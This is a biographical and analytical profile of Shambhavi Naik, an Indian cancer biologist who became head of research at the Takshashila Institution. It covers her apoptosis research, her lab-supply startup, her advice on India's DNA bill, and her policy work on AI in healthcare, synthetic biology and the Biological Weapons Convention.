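# Shambhavi Naik: from cancer biology to head of research at the Takshashila Institution

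## What did Naik research as a cancer biologist, and why did she leave the laboratory?

Shambhavi Naik is an Indian cancer biologist who became a public policy analyst. She chairs the Advanced Biology programme at the Takshashila Institution, an independent public policy think tank and school in Bengaluru. The programme studies the governance of new life science technologies. The Australian National University's profile *Shambhavi Naik* also lists her as Takshashila's head of research. Before moving into policy, she worked in laboratories in Britain and India, mostly studying how to make breast cancer cells die, and founded a company that supplied research laboratories.

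Naik studied biochemistry at Ramnarain Ruia College in Mumbai and took a master's degree in the UK. She did her doctorate at the University of Leicester, in the Toxicology Unit of Britain's Medical Research Council (MRC), under Marion MacFarlane and Gerald Cohen, and received her PhD in November 2011. She then moved to Bengaluru, where she spent more than three years as a postdoctoral fellow at the National Centre for Biological Sciences (NCBS) and inStem, a stem cell research institute, according to the Takshashila Institution's profile *Shambhavi Naik*.

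### Apoptosis and TRAIL

Apoptosis is programmed cell death, in which a cell dismantles itself. Enzymes called caspases cut up the cell's proteins and trigger the breakdown of its DNA, and the cell shrinks into fragments that its neighbours clear away. A cell that dies of injury, by contrast, tends to burst and spill its contents. Healthy tissue constantly loses worn-out and damaged cells through apoptosis. Many cancer cells have partly disabled the process, which helps them survive both their own genetic damage and cancer drugs.

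TRAIL is a signalling protein that can trigger apoptosis from outside the cell by binding to either of two surface receptors, TRAIL-R1 and TRAIL-R2, which many papers call death receptors 4 and 5. *Ionizing Radiation Increases Death Receptor 5 (DR5)-Mediated Cell Death* describes how the bound receptor then recruits an adaptor protein, FADD, and an inactive enzyme, pro-caspase-8. Biologists call the receptor, adaptor and enzyme together the death-inducing signalling complex (DISC). Once active, caspase-8 cuts a second enzyme, caspase-3, into its working form, which kills the cell. TRAIL also binds to three other receptors, which do not kill the cell and compete with the two that do.

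Cancer researchers took an interest in TRAIL because it kills many tumour cells and spares most normal ones, which makes it much more selective than chemotherapy. But while TRAIL kills most cell lines, the tumour cells that laboratories grow indefinitely in dishes, most tumours fresh from patients resist it. *Helping Apo2L/TRAIL in the Battle*, a review of TRAIL therapies, lists several causes: too few death receptors on the cell surface, too many decoy receptors, faulty assembly of the DISC, and an excess of proteins that block apoptosis later in the pathway. In some cancers TRAIL can even promote migration and invasion, so giving it to a patient with a resistant tumour might do harm.

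### The thesis

TRAIL binds to both death receptors, TRAIL-R1 and TRAIL-R2, so treating cells with it does not reveal which receptor triggers cell death. The Leicester group had versions of the protein that each bind to only one receptor. In earlier work on chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a cancer of white blood cells, the group had combined each version with a histone deacetylase inhibitor, a drug that alters how cells read their genes. Only the combination with the TRAIL-R1 version killed the patients' leukaemia cells. In her thesis, *Characterisation of TRAIL Receptor Signalling To Apoptosis in Pre-clinical Models of Breast Cancer* (2011), Naik asked whether breast cancer cells show a similar bias towards one receptor.

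Naik worked with breast cancer cell lines, pieces of patients' tumours (explants), and tumour-initiating cells, which can start a new tumour, from patients whose cancer had spread. The explants mattered most for the clinical question because cells in a dish usually grow as a flat layer of a single type, and may respond to a drug quite differently from cells packed into a tumour. She kept the explants alive in a three-dimensional culture that preserved the tumour's structure, so she could watch cancerous and normal cells respond side by side.

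TRAIL-R1 was the main working death receptor in the cell lines, in mucinous carcinomas (an uncommon type of breast tumour that produces mucus) and in the cells from metastatic patients. This was true whether or not the cancer carried the oestrogen receptor, which determines whether hormone-blocking drugs are likely to help. A conference poster from the same project, *A TRAIL-R1-specific ligand in combination with doxorubicin* by Twiddy, Naik, Mistry and colleagues (2010), reported that every cell line sensitive to TRAIL responded only to the version specific to TRAIL-R1.

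Invasive ductal and lobular carcinomas, which make up the great majority of breast cancers, resisted TRAIL. Naik therefore tried to sensitise them with doxorubicin, a standard breast cancer chemotherapy that damages DNA. To see how it might help, she studied T47D, a resistant cell line. T47D cells carry both death receptors, so a lack of receptors cannot explain their resistance. After doxorubicin, TRAIL assembled more of the DISC in these cells and they died, so the drug had eased a blockage at the start of the pathway. As Twiddy and colleagues reported, the TRAIL-R1 version killed the cells here too.

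In the explants, the combination also triggered apoptosis in tumour cells but not in normal cells. In four invasive tumours, doxorubicin made the cancer cells more sensitive to the TRAIL-R1 version than to the TRAIL-R2 version. Naik concluded that combining a drug that targets TRAIL-R1 with a sensitising agent such as doxorubicin was a promising way to treat breast cancer.

Doxorubicin can damage the heart, so part of the appeal was that a small dose, just enough to prime tumour cells for TRAIL, might spare patients some of that harm. The explants could not test this because they contained only breast tissue, and the survival of normal breast cells is little evidence of safety for other organs. Four tumours is also a small sample for a disease as varied as breast cancer. The leukaemia result makes it less likely that the preference for TRAIL-R1 was peculiar to those four, but the preference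 does not extend to every cancer or treatment. *Ionizing Radiation Increases Death Receptor 5 (DR5)-Mediated Cell Death* reports the opposite bias in tumour spheroids (small balls of cancer cells), where radiation increased killing through TRAIL-R2 but not TRAIL-R1.

The first generation of drugs acting on TRAIL receptors, including the TRAIL-R1 antibody mapatumumab, was safe in patients but had little or no benefit, according to *Turn TRAIL Into Better Anticancer Therapeutic Through TRAIL Fusion Proteins*.

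### Notch4

The thesis did not explain why some breast cancer cells die much more readily than others. Naik investigated one possible reason with MacFarlane, her former supervisor, and Apurva Sarin, a cell biologist in Bengaluru. *Notch4 Signaling Confers Susceptibility to TRAIL-Induced Apoptosis in Breast Cancer Cells* (Naik, MacFarlane and Sarin, 2015) examined the Notch proteins, a family of receptors that help determine what cells become as tissues develop. When a neighbouring cell activates a Notch receptor, enzymes cut off the part of the receptor inside the cell, and this fragment travels to the nucleus and switches genes on. Earlier research had linked high activity of two members of the family, Notch1 and Notch4, to the progression of breast cancer.

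The team raised and lowered Notch activity and measured how the cells then responded to TRAIL. They lowered it with short pieces of RNA that stop a cell from making a chosen protein. They raised it by having cells produce the inner fragment of Notch1 or Notch4, which supplies the signal without a neighbouring cell to start it. Notch4 made the tumour cells more sensitive to TRAIL, but Notch1 did not.

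They also identified part of the mechanism. The effect depended on CBF1, the protein through which Notch fragments usually act on genes, so Notch4 was probably changing which genes the cells used. Notch1 generally works through CBF1 too, so CBF1 alone cannot explain why the two differ. The cells died through the action of caspase-8, as they normally do in response to TRAIL, and two other proteins, Bid and Bak, regulated the process. In the standard account, caspase-8 cuts Bid, and Bid then prompts Bak to make holes in the outer membrane of the mitochondria, the structures that supply the cell's energy. Proteins leak out through the holes and activate more caspases, which many cells need in order to die.

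Adding a protein artificially can produce effects that never occur at natural levels, so the team's results on the cells' own Notch4 are stronger evidence. This natural Notch4 influenced sensitivity to TRAIL in basal-like cell lines, which mostly lack the oestrogen receptor, but not in luminal lines, which mostly have it. The preference for TRAIL-R1 in the thesis did not differ between the two types.

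The finding seems odd because Notch4 is associated with the progression of breast cancer, yet it also makes the cells easier to kill. Using Notch4 as a marker for the basal-like tumours most likely to respond to a TRAIL drug is more plausible than treating patients by increasing it. Naik and colleagues worked with cultured cells, so the idea would need testing in patients' tumours.

### CloudKrate and the move to policy

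Naik's next venture grew out of problems with laboratory supplies. At NCBS she managed supplies for four laboratories and saw how often late deliveries held up the work, according to a profile by NSRCEL, the start-up incubator of the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore. Experiments like hers depend on antibodies, enzymes and culture media, many of which spoil quickly. If one fails to arrive, the experiment has to wait, and living material such as a tumour explant will not keep. Naik had also worked in British laboratories and could compare them with Indian ones. When she looked into the delays, she found that both the laboratories and their suppliers contributed to them.

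In 2016 she founded CloudKrate with Pushkar Potdar to deal with the problem. Their online platform for Indian researchers had modules for laboratory inventory, suppliers' catalogues and order management. Distributors could post current prices and offers for every customer to see. In principle this dealt with both halves of the problem, since a laboratory could notice in time that it was running low and then find out who sold the item and for how much.

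Naik found the incubator NSRCEL by chance. She had just switched her daily newspaper to the *Deccan Herald*, and the first copy had an article about the Goldman Sachs programme for women founders, which led her there. She credited NSRCEL's mentors with rejecting her weaker plans and helping her develop the better ones. NSRCEL's profile of CloudKrate is glowing, but NSRCEL had trained the company and gave no figures for orders or delivery times, so the profile is better evidence of what CloudKrate set out to do than of how well its platform worked. The marketplace failed, and the company switched to handling quotations over WhatsApp, which required much less effort from customers than a new purchasing system.

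While running the company, Naik took Takshashila's postgraduate programme (PGP) in Public Policy, and she later joined the institution as an analyst. She told *Nature* that she had known she wanted to work in policy, but few scientists in India made such a move and she struggled to find anyone to advise her. Some of her mentors advised her against going into industry and argued that she should stay in academia if she wanted to influence Indian science policy. "It was almost as if I was betraying academia by leaving," she said (Takshashila Institution, *Shambhavi Naik quoted in the Nature on industry to academia transition*). She also discussed the career change and what she had learned from it in an interview with SciSoup (Takshashila Institution, *Shambhavi Naik gave an interview to Scisoup on switching careers to public policy*).

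Naik and the incubator NSRCEL gave different reasons for her leaving the laboratory. In its profile, NSRCEL described her as a scientist who lost patience with late deliveries and set out to fix them, and did not mention policy. Naik told *Nature* that she wanted to work on policy, which her mentors thought she could do better from inside a university. The two reasons are compatible, and she took the policy course while running the company, which suggests that she was acting on both.

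## What posts has Naik held at Takshashila, and whom has she advised?

Takshashila grew out of a group of bloggers who wrote about Indian foreign affairs and public policy, often under pseudonyms and around their day jobs. In April 2007 they started an online magazine, *Pragati*. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Milestones*, seven people founded the institution in mid-2009, including Nitin Pai, who is still its director. They wanted a think tank that worked mainly over the internet, and they soon decided that teaching was the best way to improve public debate.

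The policy school runs a 12-week online Graduate Certificate in Public Policy and the year-long PGP that Naik took. Its researchers study advanced biology, high-tech geopolitics, military strategy, the Indo-Pacific, economic policy and geospatial research, according to the Takshashila Institution. They publish papers, comment on draft laws and budgets, write newspaper columns and record a daily podcast. The institution also publishes a peer-reviewed journal, the *Indian Public Policy Review*. It is fairly small, with 45 staff in 2025, up from 19 in 2019, according to On Think Tanks' directory entry, *Takshashila Institution*.

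Tuition fees do not cover Takshashila's costs, so it depends on donors. In *Pay It Forward*, an appeal to its roughly 10,000 alumni, the Takshashila Institution asks them to give every year for five years and argues that a broad base of supporters keeps its research independent. The appeal does not include figures for how much each source contributes. An early grant from the philanthropist Rohini Nilekani helped the institution get started, and Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies' *The Takshashila Institution* lists it as a current grantee. The Infosys Foundation has supported its library, according to Give's *The Takshashila Institution*. Takshashila also runs courses for company executives. Some of the donations pay for financial aid to students, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Support Takshashila*.

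Takshashila calls itself non-partisan, but its code of conduct, in *Welcome to Takshashila*, requires staff to put India's national interest first. They must also keep their own opinions distinct from the institution's.

### Her posts

Naik was on the Takshashila Institution's staff by November 2019, when she spoke to a parliamentary committee about a bill on DNA profiling. An early, undated profile from the institution lists her as a research fellow in the Technology and Policy programme and as chairperson of Health and Life Sciences Policy. In 2020 she led a new health and life sciences version of the graduate certificate. She was still a research fellow in early 2021, according to the byline of *DNA Technology Regulation Bill*, her Firstpost article on the same bill.

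Her next title, chairperson of the Advanced Biology programme, appears in a Takshashila profile dated 17 January 2022, though the text may have been edited since. That profile still lists her main interests as healthcare and higher education. By July 2024, the University of Kent's *Dr Shambhavi Naik* listed them as the bioeconomy (economic activity based on biological resources and biotechnology) and biosecurity (preventing the theft, misuse or deliberate release of dangerous biological materials and knowledge).

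Her appointment as head of research is harder to date. Pranay Kotasthane, now Takshashila's deputy director, became the first to hold the post in 2017. *Milestones* gives Naik the title in its entry for 2019, but she was still signing articles as a research fellow more than a year after that. Takshashila compiled the history later and probably used the title she had by then. Its undated notice of her SciSoup interview also calls her head of research. Takshashila posted that notice between others about the sale of the Japanese chip-materials company JSR and about India and China expelling each other's journalists, both of which were in the news in mid-2023. So she most likely took over between early 2021 and mid-2023.

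She still held the post in June 2026, when the Takshashila Institution's *Team Takshashila* listed her as head of research. An earlier version, from July 2025, gave both titles, as does her profile at the Australian National University. Her individual Takshashila profile mentions only the Advanced Biology programme, but it also has the old description of her interests, so it is most likely out of date. Her University of Kent profile did not list her as head of research in July 2024, but a month later the agenda for a workshop of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, *Maximizing the Potential for Bilateral Collaboration* (2024), did.

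None of these profiles describes the head of research's duties. Naik's publications range well beyond biology, and her co-authors include Takshashila's China analysts and a specialist in public finance. That would fit a post with responsibility across programmes, but people at a small think tank often write together whatever their roles.

### The DNA bill

Naik's best-documented advice within India concerned the DNA Technology (Use and Application) Regulation Bill, which some of her profiles call by an older name, the DNA Profiling Bill. It would have created a regulator for DNA laboratories and databanks of DNA from suspects, offenders, victims, missing people and unidentified bodies. The Department of Biotechnology first drafted such a law in 2003. The Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, passed a version in January 2019, but it lapsed before the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, took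 it up. The government reintroduced the bill that July, and in October it went to the parliamentary standing committee on science and technology.

After receiving written comments from Takshashila, the committee invited Naik to speak on 27 November 2019. According to the Takshashila Institution's *Shambhavi Naik presents to the Parliamentary S & T committee*, she argued that India should introduce the databank in stages because the country had too little laboratory capacity and the public knew too little about the technology. The first stage would cover only the identification of dead bodies, where a databank is most useful, and the next would cover heinous crimes.

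Her Firstpost article gives the figures behind this argument. The Department of Biotechnology had told the committee that India had some 30 to 40 DNA experts in 15 to 18 laboratories. Together they handled fewer than 3,000 cases a year, about 2 to 3 per cent of what the country needed. A databank covering every offender would add to the demand and could stall trials that were waiting for DNA results. It might also catch few people, since only about 8 per cent of the criminals arrested in 2015 were repeat offenders. By comparison, the police find more than 36,000 unidentified bodies a year.

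Even the first stage of Naik's own proposal would have needed a large expansion of the laboratories, because 36,000 bodies is at least twelve times the number of cases they were handling. She did call for more investment in laboratories, and without it staging would have postponed the shortage more than solved it.

The committee's report reached the Lok Sabha on 3 February 2021, according to the Internet Freedom Foundation's *#ParliamentUpdate*. Naik reported that it recommended limiting the bill to a defined purpose and deleting DNA data once a case closed. The committee also wanted the people running the database to be independent of the government, according to The Wire Science. Naik thought the committee had dealt with the bill's vague purpose and its permanent storage of data, but had done too little about privacy and laboratory capacity. She wanted Parliament to wait for a data protection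 law before debating the bill. She also still argued for a staged introduction, which suggests that the committee had not taken up her main proposal.

The government withdrew the bill on 24 July 2023, as the Lok Sabha's *Progress of Bills during the week ended on Friday, the 28th July* (2023) records. According to India TV's *DNA Technology Bill withdrawn from Lok Sabha*, it did so because criminal procedure legislation already covered most of the bill's provisions. Jairam Ramesh of the opposition Congress party alleged that the government was avoiding the protections the committee had asked for, as Udayavani's *Govt withdrew DNA Bill as it didn’t want elaborate safeguards* (2023) reports.

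According to her profiles, Naik worked with the committee to strengthen the bill. That is a generous description of one written submission from her institution and one appearance in person, both reported by Takshashila. Still, committees do not hear everyone who writes to them, so the invitation has some significance.

### Genetically modified crops and gene editing

According to several profiles, Naik sat on the drafting committee for India's risk assessment of genetically modified crops. The University of Kent adds that the Department of Biotechnology piloted the work. A biography of her in the National Academies' *Biotechnology Cooperation for the U.S.-India Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology* repeats the claim. None of these accounts gives a date, names the document or explains which part she drafted, and all probably draw on one biography that Naik or Takshashila supplied.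 There is no particular reason to doubt that she sat on the committee, but the accounts don't show what the committee changed.

In 2020 Naik commented as a stakeholder in a consultation on draft guidelines for regulating gene-edited organisms, according to *Milestones*. The Review Committee on Genetic Manipulation, a body within the Department of Biotechnology, had called the consultation. Gene editing alters an organism's DNA at a chosen point and need not add genes from another species, so regulators have to decide whether to treat the result like a conventional genetically modified crop.

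The claim about the World Health Organization (WHO) has the least support. According to Naik's Takshashila profile, she participated in developing WHO guidelines on the governance of gene editing. This may refer to the governance framework for human genome editing that the WHO published in 2021. "Participated" could mean anything from sitting on an expert committee to answering a consultation. Her biographies at Kent, the Australian National University and the National Academies list other advisory work but not the WHO, so her contribution was probably minor.

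### Think20

Think20 is a network of think tanks that sends policy proposals to the G20, the group of large economies. During India's G20 presidency in 2023, Naik co-chaired Think20's task force on the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members set for 2030. According to the University of Kent, the work consisted of reviewing ideas, discussing them with experts and compiling recommendations for the G20 summit.

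Her profiles are also the source for the co-chairmanship, but Takshashila's publications list includes four Think20 policy briefs that she co-wrote. One proposed a distributed network of stockpiles of essential medical supplies, and another proposed global teams to detect and respond to disease outbreaks. The third was about halving malnutrition across G20 countries by 2030, and the fourth was about scientific advice on biological threats. Think20 can only make recommendations, and her profiles include no claim that the G20 adopted any from the task force.

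### Biotechnology cooperation with the United States

There is much better evidence for Naik's part in a US project on biotechnology. In May 2022, India and the United States announced an Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) to bring their governments, companies and universities closer together on strategic technologies. The US State Department then sponsored workshops by the National Academies, in partnership with the Indian National Science Academy, on what the two countries could do together in biotechnology. The subjects included genomics, synthetic biology (designing and building organisms or biological parts with new functions), biomanufacturing and their regulation.

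The National Academies list Naik as one of ten members of the planning committee, alongside scientists from Stanford, Purdue, the vaccine maker Bharat Biotech and the DNA synthesis company Twist Bioscience. At the first workshop, held online on 28 August 2024, she was scheduled to give framing remarks on the obstacles to cooperation and how to overcome them, in a twenty-minute slot shared with Ramaswamy Subramanian of Purdue. Subramanian was one of the founding deans of inStem, where Naik had been a postdoctoral fellow.

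The main meeting took place in New Delhi from 9 to 11 September. Its agenda, the National Academies' *U.S.-India Biotechnology Cooperation* (2024), lists eight of the ten planners as moderators or speakers, but not Naik. She may well have attended, and planners do much of their work before a meeting starts, but her visible role was in the first workshop.

The National Academies list the project as recently completed and promised to publish its peer-reviewed proceedings for free. The project aimed to inform cooperation between the two governments, so any effect would depend on officials' later decisions.

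### The Biological Weapons Convention

Naik was selected for an expert group on strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The treaty has no inspectorate to check compliance, and advances in biotechnology keep changing what inspectors would need to look for. The International Science Council, a worldwide federation of scientific bodies, formed the group. The Takshashila Institution announced Naik's selection in a short, undated notice, *Shambhavi Naik selected for the International Science Council Expert Group*, and the Australian National University also lists her as a member.

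The International Science Council's *Dr. Shambhavi Naik*, last updated in September 2024, describes her publications on the convention and her attendance at disarmament conferences and Indo-US biosecurity dialogues. It also lists an affiliation with the Indian National Science Academy but doesn't explain what that involves. She had already published her own proposals for the convention, which makes her a natural choice for the group. None of these accounts makes clear what the group has recommended or how much of it came from her.

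### Outside affiliations

Naik is an expert associate of the Australian National University and an affiliated researcher at the University of Kent's Centre for Global Science and Epistemic Justice. Her Australian profile calls it the Centre for *Open* Science and Epistemic Justice, presumably by mistake, since Kent uses "Global". Both Kent and Takshashila list her as a consultant to InKlude Labs, though neither describes the work. Saurabh Todi, a Takshashila colleague and frequent co-author, has also consulted for InKlude Labs.

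According to the National Academies' biography, she also sits on the editorial board of *Dialogue*, a journal of the Indian Academy of Sciences, and represented India at the BRICS Academic Forum in 2019. The biography lists her as chief executive of CloudKrate, so she apparently kept her laboratory supply company while running research at Takshashila.

Naik's Australian collaborations have produced the most policy work. She and collaborators at the Australian National University won a grant from Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade to study the ethical use of synthetic biology in the Indo-Pacific, and later published a report.

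## What do Naik's main policy publications argue?

Most of Naik's policy publications are about how governments should regulate a technology before anyone knows how useful or dangerous it will be. Her most general answer is a January 2025 paper with Bharath Reddy, who works on high-tech geopolitics at Takshashila. The paper, which came out after most of her work on biology, sets out a method for regulating any new technology.

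### A method for governing new technologies

*A Framework for Governing Emerging Technologies* (Reddy and Naik, 2025) starts from the "pacing problem", the delay between a technology's arrival and the laws to govern it. Strict early rules can stifle an invention whose risks are still uncertain, and everyone with a stake in the technology tries to shape the rules.

Their eight-step method adapts one by the policy scholar Eugene Bardach, which begins by defining the problem. Reddy and Naik add more work before that point. Analysts first study what the technology costs, who supplies its parts, how mature it is and how it compares with whatever it would replace. Maturity matters because, as a product spreads, regulators learn more about its risks and more people are exposed to them. Naik and three Takshashila colleagues had applied this idea to gene editing in a 2017 paper, which recommended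 tighter safety rules as an application gets closer to public release. Reddy and Naik also want analysts to question whether a technology should be called "strategic", since a government that calls everything strategic cannot set priorities.

The second step is to work out how individuals, markets, society and government will each respond. Naik used a similar division in *Biotechnology through a Samaj-Sarkaar-Bazaar lens* (the Hindi words mean society, state and market), which the Takshashila Institution published in May 2025.

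The third step deals with moral objections, using gene editing as an example. Some people think it goes against nature, and others fear it will worsen inequality. Subsidies can widen access to a new therapy, but no policy can settle questions of faith, so Reddy and Naik recommend consulting the public on those without necessarily letting the answer dictate policy.

In step four, analysts turn these concerns into specific objectives. Many aim to correct a market failure, such as a monopoly, harm to third parties, or buyers who know much less than sellers. Others concern economic growth or national autonomy. An objective should not presuppose a solution, so Reddy and Naik suggest checking that it has at least three mutually exclusive solutions.

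AI is the paper's main example in the later steps, though the paper does not take any single technology through all eight. Suppose a government wants to protect consumers from the risks of AI. In step five it lists its options, which might be disclosure, technical standards, compulsory audits or fines. It also chooses criteria for comparing them, such as effectiveness, cost and fairness. In step six it compares each option with doing nothing, predicting what the option would do, who would lose from it and whether the state has the staff to run it. In step seven it chooses between the options and also between its own objectives, since the rules that protect consumers best may hold back an industry it wants to build. In step eight it explains the policy, giving the conclusion first and leaving out most of the analysis.

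Step seven, balancing interests, is the hardest, and Reddy and Naik give no rule for it. They concede that it is "more of an art than a science". Two analysts could follow every step and recommend opposite policies. If both left out their working, as step eight advises, outsiders would struggle to see why they disagreed. The method is more useful as a checklist than as a way to choose between policies.

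### AI in medicine

Naik's most substantial publication on AI in the life sciences is *A framework for the governance of AI in healthcare for India* (Naik and Reddy, 2025). It sorts medical uses of AI by how much commercial and public interest each attracts. Naik and Reddy argue that companies have little reason to build tools for diseases that mainly affect the poor, so the government should offer money or guarantee purchases. For medical imaging, which attracts both kinds of interest, they argue that the main task is to make developers disclose their products' limits, because hospitals and patients may not know them.

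A technology's category can depend on where it is used. Software that reads scans is mostly a commercial product in a city with plenty of specialists, but it may fill a real gap in a rural district with few, and Naik and Reddy would have the government deploy it there.

They then break each use into tasks and estimate how AI will affect each task over the next ten years, the following ten, and after that. In imaging, they expect AI to help with processing and diagnosis in the first decade, and robots might help prepare patients in the second. Ten years is a long first period for a technology that changes within months, though they call for periodic reviews.

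The main risk they see in imaging is that doctors will defer to the software and ignore evidence against it. They argue that keeping a "human in the loop" will not be enough to prevent this, so hospitals must redesign their work and retrain staff. Yet they also rely on that human to be accountable for the diagnosis, which only works if the person still exercises independent judgement.

Naik and Reddy recommend training medical AI on Indian data and setting standards for data quality, accuracy and explainability. They also want drug developers to have access to publicly funded genome data, with consent and anonymity protected. They note that the Indian Council of Medical Research's ethical guidelines on AI cover only research involving people or their biological data, so work on pathogens, animals and plants could fall outside them.

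The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *Strategy for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare for India* (2026) also calls for clear risk categories, strong evaluation, training within institutions and continuous monitoring. These are standard in AI policy, so the overlap is weak evidence that the ministry drew on Naik and Reddy's paper.

Naik has since written about brain-computer interfaces, which the healthcare paper had classed as products of high commercial but low public interest. The Takshashila Institution published her *Conceptual Frameworks for Assessing Brain-Computer Interfaces* in August 2025.

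### Synthetic biology in the Indo-Pacific

Naik's project with the Australian National University dealt with countries that have fewer regulators and less money. According to the Centre for Global Science and Epistemic Justice's *Ethical Frameworks for Deployment of Synthetic Biology in the Indo-Pacific*, the Australian government gave the university and InKlude Labs a grant through a partnership with India on cyber and critical technology, and Naik took part as an InKlude consultant.

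The team began with a literature review, *New Ethical Frameworks for Synthetic Biology in the Indo-Pacific* (Van Der Kley, Naik and colleagues, 2023), which found many agreements on sharing genetic resources but a shortage of ethical frameworks for gene editing. They then consulted 89 people in 19 countries, released a draft for public comment in July 2024 and published the final report that September. Of the 89 people, 61 were academics, 18 worked in industry and 10 worked in government, which is few for a report meant to guide governments.

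In the final report, *Ethical Frameworks for Deployment of Synthetic Biology in the Indo-Pacific* (2024), Dirk van der Kley, Naik, Henry Dixson, Saurabh Todi and Daniel Pavlich cover engineered organisms, genetic data and public engagement. They argue that regulators should assess non-human organisms by how far their traits differ from those of their natural relatives and whether they can reproduce in the wild, rather than by the number of DNA changes. An organism affects its surroundings through its traits, and one DNA change can transform it while a hundred may have no visible effect.

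An organism that differs greatly from its natural relatives and can reproduce should stay in containment until there is good evidence that it is safe and that its benefits outweigh its risks. If it differs greatly but cannot reproduce, an expert group should write specific rules for it. A crop that closely resembles its natural relatives and produces sterile seed needs only general safety standards. If that crop were fertile, regulators could allow it on the market and monitor it there.

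The proposal to regulate fertile, natural-looking organisms lightly is the most open to challenge. Van der Kley and colleagues justify it by arguing that ordinary breeding could in theory have produced the same organisms. But natural species can also become invasive in a new place, and the report acknowledges that an organism's risk changes as it moves between habitats. That is a reason to keep the traditional environmental risk assessment, which the proposal would replace with a test of whether the organism can reproduce.

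They recommend three levels of access to genetic data. Anyone can use open data, users must apply for controlled data, and a government agency decides case by case who can use restricted data. For human data, the level depends on how easily someone could identify the donor. For other species, it depends on whether the organism lives only in one region, since its home country could then hope to profit from it. In both cases, the level also depends on how much the world would benefit from sharing the data.

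| Type of data | Low global impact | High global impact |
|---|---|---|
| Human, donor hard to identify | Open | Controlled |
| Human, donor easy to identify | Controlled | Restricted |
| Other species, widespread | Open | Open |
| Other species, found in one region | Controlled | Restricted |

The report's example of a widespread organism is *C. difficile*, a bacterium that infects hospital patients around the world. Its example of a regional one is a hypothetical Amazonian fern that might yield a cancer drug.

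The results fit poorly with the authors' stated aim of beginning with the data that would help the most people. In their scheme, a higher global impact never makes data easier to access, and in three of the four rows it makes access harder. That may reflect what governments would accept, since they most want to guard valuable data, but it will do little to open up the most useful data.

For public engagement, the report sorts products by how safe people think they are and how much control people have over their exposure. Synthetic milk needs little consultation because shoppers can refuse it. A gene drive is a genetic change designed to pass to nearly all offspring and spread through a wild population. Because nobody can opt out of one, the report recommends public awareness, changes to regulation and a way for people to seek redress.

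Van der Kley and colleagues oppose blanket bans, arguing that "being too cautious also causes harm." As evidence that bans fail, they cite banned genetically modified food crops growing in parts of India and the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who in 2018 broke a scientific norm against editing the human germline. By contrast, leading gene-editing scientists called in 2023 for a moratorium on heritable human genome editing because adequate governance was not in place. Van der Kley and colleagues doubt that such a moratorium can last. Their examples show only that people break bans, and a country that cannot stop farmers from planting a banned crop may also struggle to enforce four categories of rules.

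The university's team later presented the report at a workshop with RSIS, an international studies school in Singapore, where it was the basis for discussion. The workshop is a sign of interest in the region, but not evidence that a government has adopted the report.

### Biological weapons

Naik was writing about biological weapons well before these projects. In April 2019 she assessed how new biotechnology was changing the threat to India, in the Takshashila Institution's *Assessing Measures for India to Tackle Biowarfare Threats*. She made her fullest proposals for the Biological Weapons Convention in January 2022, in a paper with her Takshashila colleague Aditya Ramanathan. Its byline gives her title as head of research, so she was appointed between early 2021 and mid-January 2022.

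Naik and Ramanathan (2022), in *The New Bioweapons Peril*, argue that biological weapons have been unattractive to states partly because they spread unpredictably and can infect the attacker's own people. Gene editing could make the weapons more reliable. Naik and Ramanathan worry less about a catastrophic attack by a state than about a limited one, such as an attack on an enemy's livestock, which might look like a natural outbreak. A threat of nuclear retaliation would not be credible against such a small attack. Terrorist groups, by contrast, would be more likely to seek mass casualties.

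The convention is poorly equipped for either. Its support unit had three staff, compared with about 500 for the equivalent treaty on chemical weapons. Members are supposed to exchange information about their laboratories and unusual outbreaks, but between 1987 and 1995 only 70 of the 139 members submitted any declaration. An expert group set up in 1991 proposed 21 measures for checking compliance, including investigations of suspect sites. The United States rejected the resulting scheme in 2001, after years of debate.

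Naik and Ramanathan propose a renewed treaty with a permanent scientific board. The board would rate risks by both the technique and the organism it is applied to, so editing the genes of a flu virus would rank far above growing a routine laboratory bacterium. It would also set minimum safety practices for laboratories. Member countries would build a shared database of diseases and pathogens to help tell natural outbreaks from deliberate ones, and agree on a standard time for detecting an unusual outbreak, perhaps 72 hours. The treaty would also set penalties for developing weapons and for breaking safety standards.

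Some of the details need work. The authors suggest referring an outbreak for an international response once it has affected, for example, more than 1,000 people in three months, which is slow for a system meant to detect outbreaks in three days. They would also demand less of small laboratories, so that safety rules don't shut out start-ups in poor countries. But they also note that a biological weapon can begin with a tiny quantity because it multiplies, so a laboratory's size is a poor guide to its danger. The risk rating should count for much more than size.

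### Bioeconomy against biosecurity

Naik's two main interests, the bioeconomy and biosecurity, conflict most directly over inspections. Inspectors with wide access to biotechnology companies would have the best chance of finding a hidden weapons programme, but they could also learn trade secrets. That fear was one reason for the American rejection in 2001. Naik and Ramanathan recommend shifting the focus from traditional inspections to the scientific board, laboratory standards and disease database.

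This protects companies but weakens security. Naik and Ramanathan admit that penalties are difficult to enforce without mandatory verification. They even suggest that verification and sanctions together might have exposed any safety failings at the Wuhan Institute of Virology early. Their plan may be easier to negotiate than inspections, but it would be much better at detecting outbreaks than at catching a state that cheats.

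In *Reevaluating Bioweapons Amid Global Political Fragility*, Naik (2023) rejected a ban on gene-editing tools. She argued that thousands of laboratories use them for beneficial research and that the risk of someone engineering a weapon is low by comparison. She wanted the tools to spread, with regulation against misuse. She also asked India to set up a surveillance hub for biological threats, provide universal healthcare and fund more gene-editing research, since gene-editing skills could also help design a vaccine against an engineered pathogen.

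Naik's reassurance in 2023 rested partly on the fact that building a weapon with gene editing still took expertise and infrastructure. In a later post for the Takshashila Institution, *What is new at the BWC?*, she warned that gene editing combined with AI lowers the barriers for terrorists and other non-state groups. The two statements are compatible, but the case for letting the tools spread widely weakens as those barriers fall.

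She wrote the post after attending the convention's working group in December 2024 as one of the International Science Council's experts. She reported that members now broadly agreed that they needed some form of verification, though companies' secrets were still an obstacle. She also described a dispute over aid to poorer members, in which some countries feared that others would use the aid to obtain commercially valuable technology. One possible solution was to divide the aid into tiers, to focus it on biosecurity and protect intellectual property. She thought the scientific advisers should include AI and cybersecurity specialists, and that the talks were neglecting the question of who would pay.

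India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, has made proposals that overlap with Naik's. The framework he proposed in December 2025 included identifying high-risk agents, overseeing research with both peaceful and military uses, and reporting incidents, according to The Tribune's *Jaishankar cautions against misuse of bio-weapons*. These ideas are common in biosecurity, so the overlap does not show that he took them from Naik.

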